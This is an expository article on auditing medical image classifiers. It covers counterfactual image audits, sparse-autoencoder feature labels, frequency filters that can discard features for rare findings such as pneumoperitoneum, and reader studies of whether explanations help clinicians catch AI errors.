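### An audit of five skin classifiers

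DeGrave, Cai and colleagues gave that comparison to dermatologists in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, published in a journal in 2023 as *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI*. They audited five classifiers on telling melanoma from harmless lesions that resemble it. Two were smartphone apps available to the public, and a later version of a third had European approval.

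For each classifier, the team trained two image generators, one for ordinary photographs and one for close-ups taken through a dermatoscope. Each generator turned an image into two versions, one classified as benign and the other as malignant. The training discouraged changes that didn't affect the classifier's output. This makes the pairs more informative than a feature's high- and low-activation images, which can differ in ways unrelated to the diagnosis.

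Two dermatologists, each with six years' experience, first rejected images with visible flaws. They then examined pairs made from 192 images for all five classifiers, in random order and without knowing which version the classifier had called malignant. For each pair, they recorded which image looked more like a melanoma and how the two differed. At first they described the differences in their own words, and the team later grouped these descriptions into a list of standard terms.

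Darker pigment in the lesion was the most common difference for every classifier, and in nearly all cases it pushed the result towards melanoma, as it would for a dermatologist. The classifiers also responded to hair, brown spots and redness on the surrounding skin, and to the overall colour of the image. Some of these effects went in opposite directions in different classifiers. For example, a pinker image shifted DeepDerm's output towards benign and Scanoma's towards malignant.

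The team checked the colour finding without a generator, by shifting the colour of 20,260 dermatoscope images with a fixed formula. The results moved in the directions the dermatologists' observations had suggested. The largest average change was a fall of 0.17 in DeepDerm's output. A different camera setting could plausibly have the same effect. Most of the other findings have no such check, because no formula can remove an irregular pigment pattern and leave everything else unchanged.

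Darker surrounding skin consistently made the classifiers more likely to label ordinary photographs "malignant", but DeGrave and colleagues couldn't tell whether the classifiers were responding to skin tone or to lighting, because the generated images may mix the two. Closer agreement with experts also didn't mean greater accuracy, since Scanoma agreed best with the dermatologists about which image looked malignant, but other classifiers were more accurate.

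### An audit of eight tasks

Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023), in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, tried to change one attribute at a time. They studied eight tasks on photographs of the eye, retinal images and chest films, from detecting cataracts to predicting whether a patient smokes. Their method, StylEx, trains an image generator to preserve whatever the classifier uses. It then raises and lowers each of the generator's internal settings, keeps those that change the classifier's prediction most often, and produces pairs of images that differ in one setting.

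*Interdisciplinary Expertise to Advance Equitable Explainable AI* (2024) describes a panel of nine that reviewed each attribute and proposed what it was and why it might help the classifier. The panel consisted of two clinicians, two social scientists, a researcher who studies how people use medical devices, and the developers of StylEx. Unlike the dermatologists, the panel worked by discussion, so its results are agreed interpretations rather than counts from independent readers.

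Many attributes were familiar signs of disease, such as the spokes of a cataract or an enlarged left ventricle. Others were probably shortcuts. Thicker eyeliner raised the prediction of low haemoglobin, and it also went with a higher prediction that the patient was female. Low haemoglobin is common in women of reproductive age, so the panel suspected that the classifier was using make-up as a sign of sex. On chest films, exposure affected the prediction of "abnormal", perhaps because portable machines vary more in exposure and hospitals often use them for sicker patients. (The paper is inconsistent about the direction, giving over-exposure in its results and under-exposure in its abstract.)

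A label can correctly describe a feature without explaining why it affects the classifier's prediction. In the classifier that predicted race from chest films, collarbones higher relative to the lungs lowered the prediction that the patient was Black. The panel knew that bedside films tend to show the collarbones higher, and expected more bedside films among Black patients because of higher hospitalisation rates, but that would have produced the opposite effect. The panel agreed on what had changed in the image but could only guess why it affected the prediction. For some other attributes, the experts couldn't describe the change at all. Lang and colleagues say that their method does not establish causes and is not meant to explain individual results in the clinic.

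### What reports leave out

Some automated labelling, though not in either audit, uses radiology reports to describe what the images show, and reports are selective. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues compared a radiologist's review with the labels in a public set of limb X-rays, which marks each case as normal or abnormal. They found that the labels marked 92 per cent of fractures as abnormal, but only 60 per cent of cases of degenerative joint disease. They suggest that radiologists often leave out findings that don't matter for the patient's care.

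If reports mentioned degenerative disease in only 60 of every 100 images that show it, a perfect label for a feature that responds to the disease would get an F1 of 0.75 when judged from the reports alone, even with no false positives. Selective reporting could also produce a wrong label. If every report on a treated patient mentions the pneumothorax, but only half mention a chest drain that has been in place for days, "pneumothorax" fits the reports on the images that most activate the drain feature better than "chest drain" does.

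The diagnoses in ChestX-ray14 also came from reports, so testing the label against them wouldn't solve the problem. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* repeats its main test on a dataset in which a radiologist outlined every pneumothorax on the film itself. A developer could use such outlines to test the label "collapsed lung", but would still need someone to mark the chest drains.

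### What the autoencoder leaves out

An autoencoder rebuilds the classifier's internal state imperfectly. If $\hat{h}$ is the rebuilt state and $e$ the remainder, a score that is a weighted sum of internal numbers splits into two parts:

$$s = u \cdot \hat{h} + u \cdot e$$

Labels can describe only the part of the model's original state that the autoencoder's features capture. Peng and colleagues give the loss of the remaining information as a reason detectors built on these features do worse than detectors built on the original state.

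The part of the signal that an autoencoder leaves unexplained can be small and still affect the classifier's score. The autoencoder that Sadanandan and Behzadan used left 0.54 per cent of the variance unexplained. Variance is a squared quantity, so the remainder is typically about 7 per cent of the size of the whole (the square root of 0.0054). If a classifier weighted the remainder's direction about 14 times as heavily as the rest, the unlabelled part would influence the score as much as all the labelled features together. A faint lung edge on a few untreated patients' films adds very little to the variance across a dataset, so an autoencoder could omit it with almost no increase in its training loss.

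A developer can measure this by feeding the rebuilt state into the rest of the classifier and checking how the diagnoses change, separately for films with and without drains. However, Sadanandan and Behzadan found that using the full rebuilt state introduced artefacts, so they subtracted one feature at a time and left the remainder in place. Tang and colleagues' chest X-ray design avoids this problem at the last step because it calculates the score from the features alone.

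### Features that work together

Switching off one feature at a time can also miss a shortcut when several features can each produce the same score. Suppose the pneumothorax score is 1 if either the drain feature or the lung-edge feature is active, and 0 otherwise. Both are active on a treated patient's film. Switching off either one alone leaves the score at 1, so each appears unnecessary, but switching off both reduces it to 0.

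Sadanandan and Behzadan separately switched off the five MedGemma features that changed most between wordings of a question. Switching off each one reduced the share of questions with a changed answer by 18 to 31 per cent. No single label could account for why answers changed with the wording. Testing every pair of features is feasible for a finding that depends on 50 features, which form 1,225 pairs, but an autoencoder with 49,152 features has about 1.2 billion pairs.

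Features cannot interact in the last step of Tang and colleagues' model because it is a weighted sum, in which a given activation of one feature always adds the same amount, regardless of the others. But an earlier layer could already have combined the drain and the lung edge into one feature, and its label might mention only one of them.

### Labels as leads

Peng and colleagues respond to doubts about unreliable features by arguing that a label can be useful even if nobody trusts it. Once a label has suggested a concept, people can mark that concept directly on the data and test whether it matters, without using the feature's activations. For the label "chest drain", that test would be the comparison Oakden-Rayner and colleagues made. If the label was wrong, the comparison shows no difference, and the developer has lost only the time spent marking films.

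Leads can also come from reviewing errors, which is how Oakden-Rayner and colleagues' radiologist found the drain problem. A simple clustering program then separated the pneumothorax films into two groups. Drains appeared in 17 per cent of the films in the group with many errors and 84 per cent of those in the group with few. The same program found little on the limb X-rays. Labels might do better where reviewers don't recognise a pattern in the errors, as could easily have happened with the eyeliner.

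Using labels as leads works best when the labels look suspicious. A developer who sees a feature labelled "chest drain" will test whether the classifier relies on drains, but is unlikely to do so if the same feature is labelled "collapsed lung", because that is what everyone hopes to find. Developers therefore also have to test features with reassuring labels, starting with those that change the score most when switched off. For pneumothorax, that means collecting films of collapsed lungs without drains, even if no label mentions a drain.

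## Can a frequency filter hide rare but dangerous findings?

Before labelling starts, developers often remove features that look useless. One way is to use a *frequency filter*, a rule that discards features active on too few or too many images. A feature that responds only to a rare emergency is active on very few images, so the filter may discard it as noise. It would then never be labelled, and the developer could not follow it up.

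One such emergency is pneumoperitoneum, or free air in the abdomen, which is often a sign of a hole in the stomach or bowel. On an upright chest film it can appear as a thin dark crescent under the diaphragm. *Sensitivity and Specificity Evaluation of Deep Learning Models for Detection of Pneumoperitoneum* (2020) describes it as a critical finding that needs a surgeon's attention at once.

### Why developers discard features

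A feature that is never active has no high-activation images, so a labelling model has nothing to describe. About 30 per cent of the features in Renzulli and colleagues' autoencoder were never active. If a feature is active on every film, there are no films where it is inactive to use for comparison.

Features active on only a handful of films are harder to judge. Some respond to something real but rare, and others to nothing in particular. Either way, there may be too few examples to write a label and then test it on different films. Bouzid and colleagues' procedure for MAIRA-2 needs about 125 active examples, 25 to write the label and 100 to test it.

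Filtering also saves experts time. At two minutes per feature, an expert would need 50,000 hours to review 1.5 million features, but about 167 hours to review 5,000.

Some developers deal with inactive features during training, when they can still be retrained, rather than filtering them out afterwards. *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations* (2026), a study of a model for patient records rather than images, restarts any feature that has been inactive for 1,000 training steps, using the inputs that the autoencoder currently rebuilds worst. This need not erase features for rare findings. At 256 films per step, 1,000 steps cover 256,000 films, so a finding present on 1 film in 2,000 would appear about 128 times. The worst-rebuilt inputs may also include unusual films.

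### The filter in CXR-LanIC

Tang and colleagues describe their filter for a research chest X-ray classifier in enough detail for readers to work out its effects. They trained 100 transcoders with 15,000 features each, which gave 1.5 million candidates. Each transcoder started from different random weights and trained on a random 95 per cent of the training images.

They then applied three criteria. The ten images that activated a feature most strongly, and their reports, had to have something in common. The feature had to be active on 0.1 to 50 per cent of the training images, a range meant to exclude noisy or overly general features. Finally, a manual review gave priority to features related to the classifier's five diagnoses: an enlarged heart, fluid around the lung, fluid in the lung tissue, consolidation (air spaces filled with fluid or other material) and atelectasis (partial or complete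 collapse of lung tissue). The team chose these diagnoses because they are common and matter in heart failure.

The paper's methods section gives the number of remaining features as 500 to 1,000, but its abstract and results give 5,000, including 1,500 for the lungs, 600 for the lining around them and 400 for medical devices. The methods section also requires an AI model to confirm each feature on unseen examples with at least 80 per cent agreement, but the results describe only inspection and a comparison of report texts. In a version revised in 2026, labelling the 5,000 features with Claude 4.5 Sonnet and having radiologists review 100 test cases were both still planned. The paper includes no audit of the discarded features, which number about 1,495,000 if 5,000 remained.

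Tang and colleagues nevertheless write that using many transcoders ensures that they capture rare but clinically important findings, such as pneumothorax. This may help, because Paulo and Belrose found that autoencoders with different random starts learn partly different features, so a hundred transcoders are more likely than one to learn a rare feature. But every transcoder trained on nearly the same set of films, so a rare finding was about equally rare for all of them. Even if one did learn a feature for that finding, the frequency filter could still remove it.

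Pneumothorax is also a weak test of the claim. It is common enough to pass the 0.1 per cent limit easily, and it isn't one of the five diagnoses, so the final classifier doesn't score it.

The transcoder receives the radiologist's report as well as the film, so a feature could be active because the report contains the word "pneumothorax". Its activation frequency would then partly measure how often radiologists write the word. A new film has no report until someone reads it, and the paper doesn't explain what the transcoder would receive instead. The frequencies measured in training may therefore differ from those in clinical use.

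### What 0.1 per cent means in films

The training set has 205,845 images, so a feature has to be active on at least 206 of them to pass the filter. A finding present on 1 image in 2,000 would appear on about 103. The filter would discard a feature that is active on exactly those images, even though it would be the ideal detector for the finding.

| Feature | Active films | Activation frequency | Result |
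|---|---|---|---|
| Active on every film with the finding and no others | 103 | 0.05% | Discarded |
| The same, but also active by mistake on 0.2% of other films | 514 | 0.25% | Kept |
| Active on 60% of the films with a commoner finding (0.15% of films) and no others | 185 | 0.09% | Discarded |

The filter keeps the second feature because false positives make it activate more often. Only 20 per cent of the films that activate it show the finding. The consistency check might then reject this feature too, leaving the finding with no feature on the list. But if the check uses only the ten images that activate the feature most strongly, and all ten show the finding, the feature would pass with a label that is wrong for 80 per cent of the films that activate it.

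A limit of 0.1 per cent may sound as if it removes only extreme cases, but each transcoder allows just 32 of its 15,000 features to be active on an image. The average activation frequency can therefore be no higher than

$$\frac{32}{15{,}000} = 0.21\%$$

and the limit is about half of that. If 16 features were active on every film, the other 14,984 would share the remaining 16 places and average only 0.107 per cent. Many ordinary features could then fall below the limit. The paper doesn't report how many features each criterion removed.

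CT and MRI encoders offer a rough comparison. Wesp and colleagues' dataset has 909,873 images, so the same 0.1 per cent limit would remove features active on fewer than 910. The median feature in the most detailed layer of their DINOv3 autoencoder was active on only 152, so the limit would remove more than half of that layer. Of the autoencoder's 3,577 features that were more coherent than chance, 2,361 were in that layer. It isn't clear how many of these coherent features were rare, and the dataset shows normal anatomy, so these figures don't show whether the filter would remove features for diseases. They do suggest that a low activation frequency is a poor sign that a feature is meaningless.

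The way a developer estimates activation frequency adds another source of error. Tang and colleagues write in one place that they computed activations across the training set and in another that they used 1,000 samples from it. If a finding is present on 1 film in 2,000, the chance that a random sample of 1,000 films contains no example is

$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{2000}\right)^{1000} \approx 0.61$$

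so the finding is absent 61 per cent of the time. In the other 39 per cent, at least one film shows it, and a single active film in 1,000 is enough to reach 0.1 per cent. The ideal detector would then pass by luck. A feature with a true frequency of 0.2 per cent, twice the limit, would be inactive on the whole sample 14 per cent of the time and fail. Even a feature that passed might have one active film among its ten "highest-activation" images, and the other nine would show nothing relevant.

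### How rare are dangerous findings?

A few radiological findings are common and most are rare, a pattern called a *long-tailed* distribution. *CXR-LT 2024* (Lin, Holste and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate of more than 4,500 distinct findings, but its own benchmark, one of the largest for chest films, covers 45. The benchmark has a frequency filter, because the team added a finding only if it occurred often enough in the data to evaluate. Testing a classifier on all 45 findings therefore doesn't measure how it performs on those too rare to include.

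*Long-Tailed Classification of Thorax Diseases on Chest X-Ray* (2022) introduced MIMIC-CXR-LT, a version of the collection that Tang and colleagues used, and searched its reports for five additional rare findings. *GazeLT* (2025) lists the number of films for each finding, and these counts total 87,493.

| Finding | Films | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax | 1,172 | 1.3% |
| Pneumoperitoneum | 32 | 0.04% |
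| Air under the skin | 27 | 0.03% |
| Air in the space between the lungs | 12 | 0.01% |

The last three are below 0.1 per cent, but these shares are probably too low because MIMIC-CXR-LT allows only one diagnosis per film. A film that shows both a pneumothorax and air under the skin can't count towards both, so the true shares could be above the limit. The table therefore shows how steeply the numbers fall, but it doesn't prove that Tang and colleagues' filter would remove a feature for free air.

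### Rare findings and rarely active features

A rare finding can depend on a feature that is often active. Suppose a feature responds to any dark area under the diaphragm. It is active on many normal films, because most people have some gas in the stomach, and also on films that show free air. The filter would keep this feature, but its label would probably be "stomach gas", so nobody reading the list would know that the classifier also uses it to detect free air, which is a surgical emergency.

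The strength of the activation may distinguish the two. *The SuperActivator Mechanism* (Goldberg, Stein and colleagues, 2025) studied directions that represent everyday concepts in models of photographs and text. It found that a small number of very strong activations were the most reliable sign of a concept, while weaker ones were often misleading. On one photograph collection, using only the strongest activations gave an F1 of 0.83, against 0.67 for averaging over the whole image.

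If medical features behave similarly, activation frequency depends heavily on the developer's threshold for "active". A feature might be weakly active on 60 per cent of films and strongly active on 0.04 per cent. The filter would discard it as too general if the threshold were zero and as too rare if the threshold were high, even though its strongest activations could mark free air.

A common finding can also be divided among many rare features. One might respond to a small pneumothorax at the top of the left lung and another to a large one on the right. Discarding one of these features matters less, because the others still cover most cases. A rarely active feature, such as one that responds to a particular necklace, may also have no medical importance.

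The most worrying case is *feature absorption*, which Klotz and colleagues list among the known failures of sparse autoencoders. A general feature stops activating on certain cases because a specialised feature activates on them instead. For example, a feature for pneumothorax might be inactive on films of tension pneumothorax, in which trapped air presses on the heart, because a second feature activates on those films. If the filter then discards the second feature for being rare, the general one still doesn't activate on them. The list would still contain "pneumothorax", and a reader would assume that it included the most dangerous kind. Nobody has shown this in a medical model.

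A classifier does not necessarily perform badly on rare findings. *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs* (2026) divided the findings in two public datasets into common, intermediate and rare groups. On ChestX-ray14, AUC rose with rarity, from 0.73–0.76 for common findings to 0.81–0.83 for rare ones, which included hernia, with only 128 training examples. A likely reason is that the most common finding, a vague category called infiltration, is also the hardest to recognise, while several rare findings look distinctive. On CheXpert, however, AUC fell from 0.84 for common findings to 0.78 for rare ones. A classifier can therefore detect a rare finding well using features that are missing from the developer's list.

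### Losses before and after the filter

Removing the filter wouldn't by itself put every rare finding on the list. The autoencoder may never have learned a feature for it. Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow*, explain why. Each training step corrects a feature's direction using the images on which the feature is active. Averaged over all images, the size of the correction is proportional to the activation frequency $\rho$:

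$$\text{average correction} \propto \rho \times \text{remaining error}$$

A feature active on 0.05 per cent of films would be learned 200 times more slowly than one active on 10 per cent if learning speed were proportional to how often a feature is active. Adam, the training method that Tang and colleagues used, partly compensates by adjusting its step sizes. In a simplified analysis with Adam, the gap shrinks to about 14 times, the square root of the frequency ratio. Training that stops when the average error levels off could leave the rare feature only partly learned.

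Developers may then choose features by a measure that puts rare ones at a disadvantage. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025), a study of language models, first cuts tens of thousands of features down to those with the highest average activation:

$$e_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |z_{ij}|$$

Here $z_{ij}$ is the activation of feature $j$ on input $i$. A free-air feature with an activation of 10 on 1 film in 2,000 averages 0.005. A feature with an activation of only 0.1 on 1 film in 10 averages 0.01, so it ranks higher.

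Selecting features by coherence, as Wesp and colleagues did, could similarly hide diseases that spread. Their measure gives a feature a higher score when the images that activate it most show the same organs. A feature for metastases might be most active on images of the liver, lungs and spine, and would then score poorly even if every image showed a metastasis.

A probe set without free air would also hide a free-air feature, just as a set of normal anatomy hides features for tumours.

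A design like Tang and colleagues' loses additional features after the frequency filter. The program averages each retained feature over the 100 transcoders and sets low values to zero. If only five transcoders had learned a feature for free air, an activation of 2 in each would average 0.1. The final step selects 20 to 50 features for each diagnosis, so at most 250 of the 5,000 retained features affect any score when there are five diagnoses.

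That selection uses a penalty on the size of the weights, which also works against rare features. Suppose the training loss is an average over all films, and each unit of weight adds a penalty of 0.01. A feature with an activation of 1 on 103 of 205,845 films can reduce the average loss by at most

$$\frac{103}{205{,}845} \approx 0.0005$$

per unit of weight. The penalty is 20 times larger, so the feature gets a weight of zero, however accurate it is. Tang and colleagues report a penalty setting of 0.01 but not how they scaled it, and they gave extra weight to less common diagnoses, so the real ratio could be different.

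### What researchers have shown so far

The filter's arithmetic follows from its rule. Researchers have also shown, with simulated data and language models, that autoencoders learn rare features slowly or miss them. We are only inferring that a medical classifier had a separate feature for a dangerous finding, that a filter discarded this feature, and that someone then made a worse decision. No published study seems to have measured how many clinical findings are lost this way.

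The consequences depend on how the developer uses the remaining features. If they only explain an existing classifier, discarding one does not change the classifier. It may still detect free air, or rely on a shortcut for it, and measuring its accuracy will not show that the label is missing. In Tang and colleagues' design, the retained features produce the score, so discarding a feature can cause a missed diagnosis. Unlike the missing label, that error would show up in a test on films with the finding, if enough such films were available.

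Researchers could study this question with existing methods. Radiologists have marked findings on the PadChest-GR films, which *CXR-LT 2026 Challenge* (Dong, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used to test classifiers on 30 findings. For each finding, researchers could look for the feature that matches it best, first among all the candidates and then among those that pass the filter. If the best match were much worse after filtering, the filter would have removed the feature that captured the finding.

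### Checking findings one by one

A developer could run the same comparison before release, using a list that radiologists write of findings the classifier must not miss. The list might include free air, tension pneumothorax and a feeding tube in the lung. Klotz and colleagues' method for matching features to annotated bird attributes would suit this comparison because it can combine several features when no single one covers the finding.

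If a finding has a good match before the filter and a poor one afterwards, the developer can restore the feature. If it has no good match before the filter, either the autoencoder didn't learn a feature for it or the classifier doesn't represent it in a form that features can capture. The developer can't tell which from the labels, and so has to test the classifier directly on films that show the finding.

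With so many candidates, some matches will be accidental. Suppose 10 of 1,400 test films show free air, and 1.5 million meaningless features are each active on 10 random films. By chance, about 45 features would be active on at least three of the free-air films, and each would have an F1 of 0.3 or more. Subtracting the score of an untrained autoencoder, as Klotz and colleagues did, would correct for this.

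This check is possible only if the developer keeps the discarded features. A published log could list how often each one activates, the images that activate it most strongly (where privacy rules allow), and the criterion it failed. A program could search the 1.5 million entries whenever a hospital added a finding to the list. The log would also show how many features each criterion removed.

A list of this kind covers only what its authors thought of, so it can't replace the search for unsuspected cues.

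### Adding rare films

The developer can also add more films with rare findings to the probe set. If 100 of 2,000 films show free air, a feature for it is active on 5 per cent of them and passes the filter. The developer then has to use the finding's true frequency to calculate how often the label would be wrong in practice.

Collecting films of rare findings is slow. To build a small test set of six rare findings from a second source, Dong and colleagues had two radiologists read 159 candidate films. Both saw at least one of the findings on 30 films, and they disagreed on 53. A third radiologist confirmed 49 of those, which brought the total to 79 films, or about 13 per finding. A judge also can't score a label reliably if radiologists disagree about what the film shows.

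Added films can also introduce a shortcut. If all the films of free air come from one surgical hospital, a feature that responds to that hospital's X-ray machine will appear to detect free air. Normal films from the same hospital would help reveal the mistake.

Artificial films avoid the shortage but have similar risks. One team in Lin and colleagues' challenge used an image generator to make 100 new films for each rare disease, with prompts that listed several findings likely to occur together. This may help train a classifier, but in labelling it could link the rare finding even more closely to the findings that usually accompany it.

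A richer probe set helps only if the autoencoder has already learned the feature. Otherwise, the rare films have to go into its training.

### Autoencoders for rare concepts

Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, trained autoencoders to capture rare concepts in language models. They note that making an autoencoder larger is inefficient, because a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens (words or parts of words) might require a billion features. They started with a small set of examples from one subject, retrieved similar text from a large collection, and continued training an existing autoencoder on that text. For physics, they used about 9,200 tokens of example text to retrieve 13.9 million tokens for training. The specialised autoencoder's features covered a much larger share of the rare physics terms than those of an autoencoder trained further on general text.

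For free air, a developer could start with a few dozen confirmed films and retrieve similar ones. But a program that compares whole films might return films of patients with a similar build rather than films showing free air, because two chest films can differ only in a thin crescent of air.

Muhamed and colleagues also tried changing the training loss so that badly rebuilt examples count for more. With $L_i$ for the loss on example $i$ and $t$ for the strength of the change, the new loss is

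$$\tilde{L} = \frac{1}{t}\log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{\,tL_i}\right)$$

Suppose nine films have a loss of 0.1 and one film, with a rare finding, has a loss of 1. The ordinary average is 0.19. With $t$ at 10, the new loss is 0.77, and nearly all of its gradient comes from the tenth film, so training strongly favours learning the rare finding. But the worst-rebuilt film in a hospital's archive could just as well be a failed exposure, which the formula would weight in the same way. Muhamed and colleagues found that the method covers more rare concepts but loses some precision.

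Vafaii and colleagues correct the training steps instead. Their method divides out the effect of activation frequency, so that in theory, and under simplified conditions, rare and common features learn at the same rate. In a simulation with 16,384 known features, it detected the rarest quarter better than the standard autoencoders they tested. It needs more computation for each input.

Neither group tested its method on medical images. Developers could also lose the benefit of both methods if they applied the same frequency filter afterwards, because a feature for a rare finding is rarely active even when it is well learned.

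### What twenty films can show

Even if a rare feature survives and gets a label, there may be too few films to test it. Suppose a feature has the label "free air under the diaphragm", and it is active on 16 of 20 films on which radiologists have confirmed free air. Its measured sensitivity is 80 per cent. A standard formula, the Wilson interval, gives the range of true values that are reasonably compatible with this result:

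$$\frac{\hat{p} + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here $\hat{p}$ is the measured share, $n$ is the number of films, and $z$ is 1.96 for a 95 per cent interval.

| Active films among those with the finding | Measured sensitivity | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 16 of 20 | 80% | 58% to 92% |
| 80 of 100 | 80% | 71% to 87% |
| 160 of 200 | 80% | 74% to 85% |
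| 20 of 20 | 100% | 84% to 100% |

With 20 films, the feature could plausibly miss anywhere from fewer than one in ten cases to two in five. Even if it detects the finding in all 20, it could still miss about one case in six. The formula also assumes that the films are independent, so several films of the same patient provide less information than the same number from different patients.

If a finding appears on 1 film in 2,000, a hospital would have to search about 40,000 films to find 20 examples. Finding 200 would take about 400,000 films, more than the 377,110 in the MIMIC-CXR collection. Developers could pool films from many hospitals, but they would then have to check whether the feature works equally well at each one, with only a few cases from most of them.

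## Do explanations help clinicians, and what would they need from a label?

Few if any studies have shown automated feature labels to clinicians and measured what they then decided. The nearest evidence comes from *reader studies*, which compare how clinicians interpret images with and without help from AI. Most of the explanations in these studies were heatmaps, but some were similar cases, clinical concepts or sentences about a single image. The results suggest that clinicians would probably like labels, but give much less reason to expect that labels would help clinicians notice when a classifier is wrong.

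### What the reader studies cover

In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) searched five databases up to November 2025 for studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of AI on medical images. Of 9,305 records, 51 studies qualified. Thirty-seven tested heatmaps or other methods that score parts of the input, 11 tested example images and six tested clinical concepts.

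None of the 33 methods the review lists labels learned features automatically. The closest are concept methods, such as training a model to predict named concepts and then the diagnosis. But people choose those concepts in advance, whereas a labelling model writes its labels after the features have been learned and may describe them wrongly.

Most of the studies were small, with a median of 10 clinicians. Ud Din and colleagues rated 31 as having a high risk of bias, 13 a moderate risk and eight a low risk. (These add up to 52, one more than the number of studies.) They rated any study with fewer than 10 clinicians as high risk, however well it was designed.

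### Liking, trusting and deciding

A clinician can like an explanation, trust the model more because of it, and still make the same decisions or worse ones. The review counted results for these outcomes separately:

| Outcome | Studies that measured it directly | Studies with a positive result |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical usefulness, mostly as rated by clinicians | 22 | 20 (91%) |
| Understanding | 33 | 25 (76%) |
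| Trust | 33 | 24 (73%) |
| Diagnostic decisions | 34 | 23 (68%) |
| Resistance to wrong AI outputs | 6 | 2 (33%) |

Even the figure for decisions probably overstates how much explanations help. One of the positive examples is a study in which 35 neurosurgeons graded brain tumours on MRI. They were right 82.5 per cent of the time alone, 87.7 per cent with the AI's prediction and 88.5 per cent when they also saw a heatmap. The prediction accounts for nearly all of the gain, and the 0.8 points added by the heatmap were not statistically significant. Of the changes the neurosurgeons made to their decisions because of the heatmap, 31 per cent were for the worse.

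*The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (2025) found the same pattern when 10 clinicians estimated fetal age from ultrasound images. Their average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 when they saw the model's predictions, and to 14.3 when they also saw explanations, but the second drop could easily be due to chance.

Clinicians' own opinions are a poor substitute for such measurements. In one study in the review, 27 ophthalmologists often overestimated how well they had understood an explanation. Doctors also disagree about which explanations they prefer. Hicks, Storås and colleagues (2024), in *Visual explanations for polyp detection*, asked 54 medical professionals which of two kinds of heatmap was more helpful on ten images of the bowel. Their agreement was 0.049, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A developer who asks a few radiologists which label format they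 prefer will therefore learn little about what other radiologists prefer.

### Concepts compared with heatmaps

The largest study of concept explanations in the review involved 46 clinicians at six hospitals, who used AI for fetal growth scans. The explanations named anatomical landmarks and aspects of image quality, and clinicians judged them useful in 75 per cent of cases. Elsewhere, the review gives 72.4 per cent for the explanations that outlined structures. These ratings are encouraging for labels, which also describe a model's workings in clinical terms, but they don't show whether the explanations helped clinicians read the scans more accurately.

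Studies of prostate MRI allow a rough comparison of explanation methods within one specialty. In one study, ten radiologists rated heatmaps and similar methods poorly for trust, understanding and usefulness, mainly because the methods marked the wrong places. A companion study, also with ten radiologists, found no improvement in detecting lesions. A third team gave seven radiologists interactive explanations based on clinical concepts, and reported better understanding, more trust and more accurate scores on PI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a prostate lesion looks. Ud Din and colleagues infer that the type of explanation matters at least as much as having one. That is plausible, but the studies also differed in design, and the third team tested only seven readers.

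Concept-based explanations can also make a wrong answer more convincing. In another small study, seeing scores for named attributes and comparisons with typical cases raised six clinicians' confidence in the model's incorrect predictions as well as its correct ones.

### Do explanations help clinicians reject wrong outputs?

In 2023, Jabbour and colleagues published a large randomised trial in *JAMA* that tested whether explanations help clinicians. According to The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, they recruited doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each clinician read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and assessed the patients for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. Of the 457 clinicians, 226 saw the AI's predictions with explanations and 231 saw the predictions without explanations.

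In the study summarised in Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023), clinicians' accuracy rose by 4.4 per cent when they saw a standard model's predictions with explanations. It fell by 11.3 per cent when they saw predictions from a deliberately biased model, and adding explanations did not prevent the fall. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the biased model's explanations plainly highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

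The label "chest drain" beside a high pneumothorax score may not make a radiologist look again, because it is the same kind of warning that clinicians in the trial mostly failed to act on. Words might be clearer than a highlighted region, but nobody seems to have tested this with feature labels.

Experience only partly protects clinicians from wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced ones. Adding a heatmap may not reduce this effect. Ud Din and colleagues cite a separate mammography experiment, with 92 radiologists and 2,760 decisions, in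 which neither heatmaps nor heatmaps with numerical scores reduced reliance on wrong suggestions.

A newer trial had more encouraging results for written explanations. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to four groups. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 cases from a short description and CT or MRI images. One group had no AI, and each of the other three saw output from the language model GPT-4 in a different format.

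| Format | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI | How often they followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) | 25–31% |
| Five possible diagnoses, each with a short reason | 65% (first choice) | 2.5 points (not significant) | 63–80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

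The ranges in the last column depend on whether the explanation was correct. Radiologists were most accurate when they saw step-by-step reasoning, and Spitzer and colleagues say it helped them spot GPT-4's mistakes. The table only partly supports that claim. Radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses far less often than those who saw the list of five, but about as often as those who saw almost no explanation.

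GPT-4 was also right more often when it reasoned step by step, so some of the gain came from better advice. When the team compared only the cases that GPT-4 got right in all three formats or wrong in all three, the reasoning had no significant advantage. It still had an advantage when they kept all the cases and adjusted for GPT-4's mistakes. The reasoning group saw only four wrong diagnoses in 20 cases, so there is little evidence on how well they rejected mistakes.

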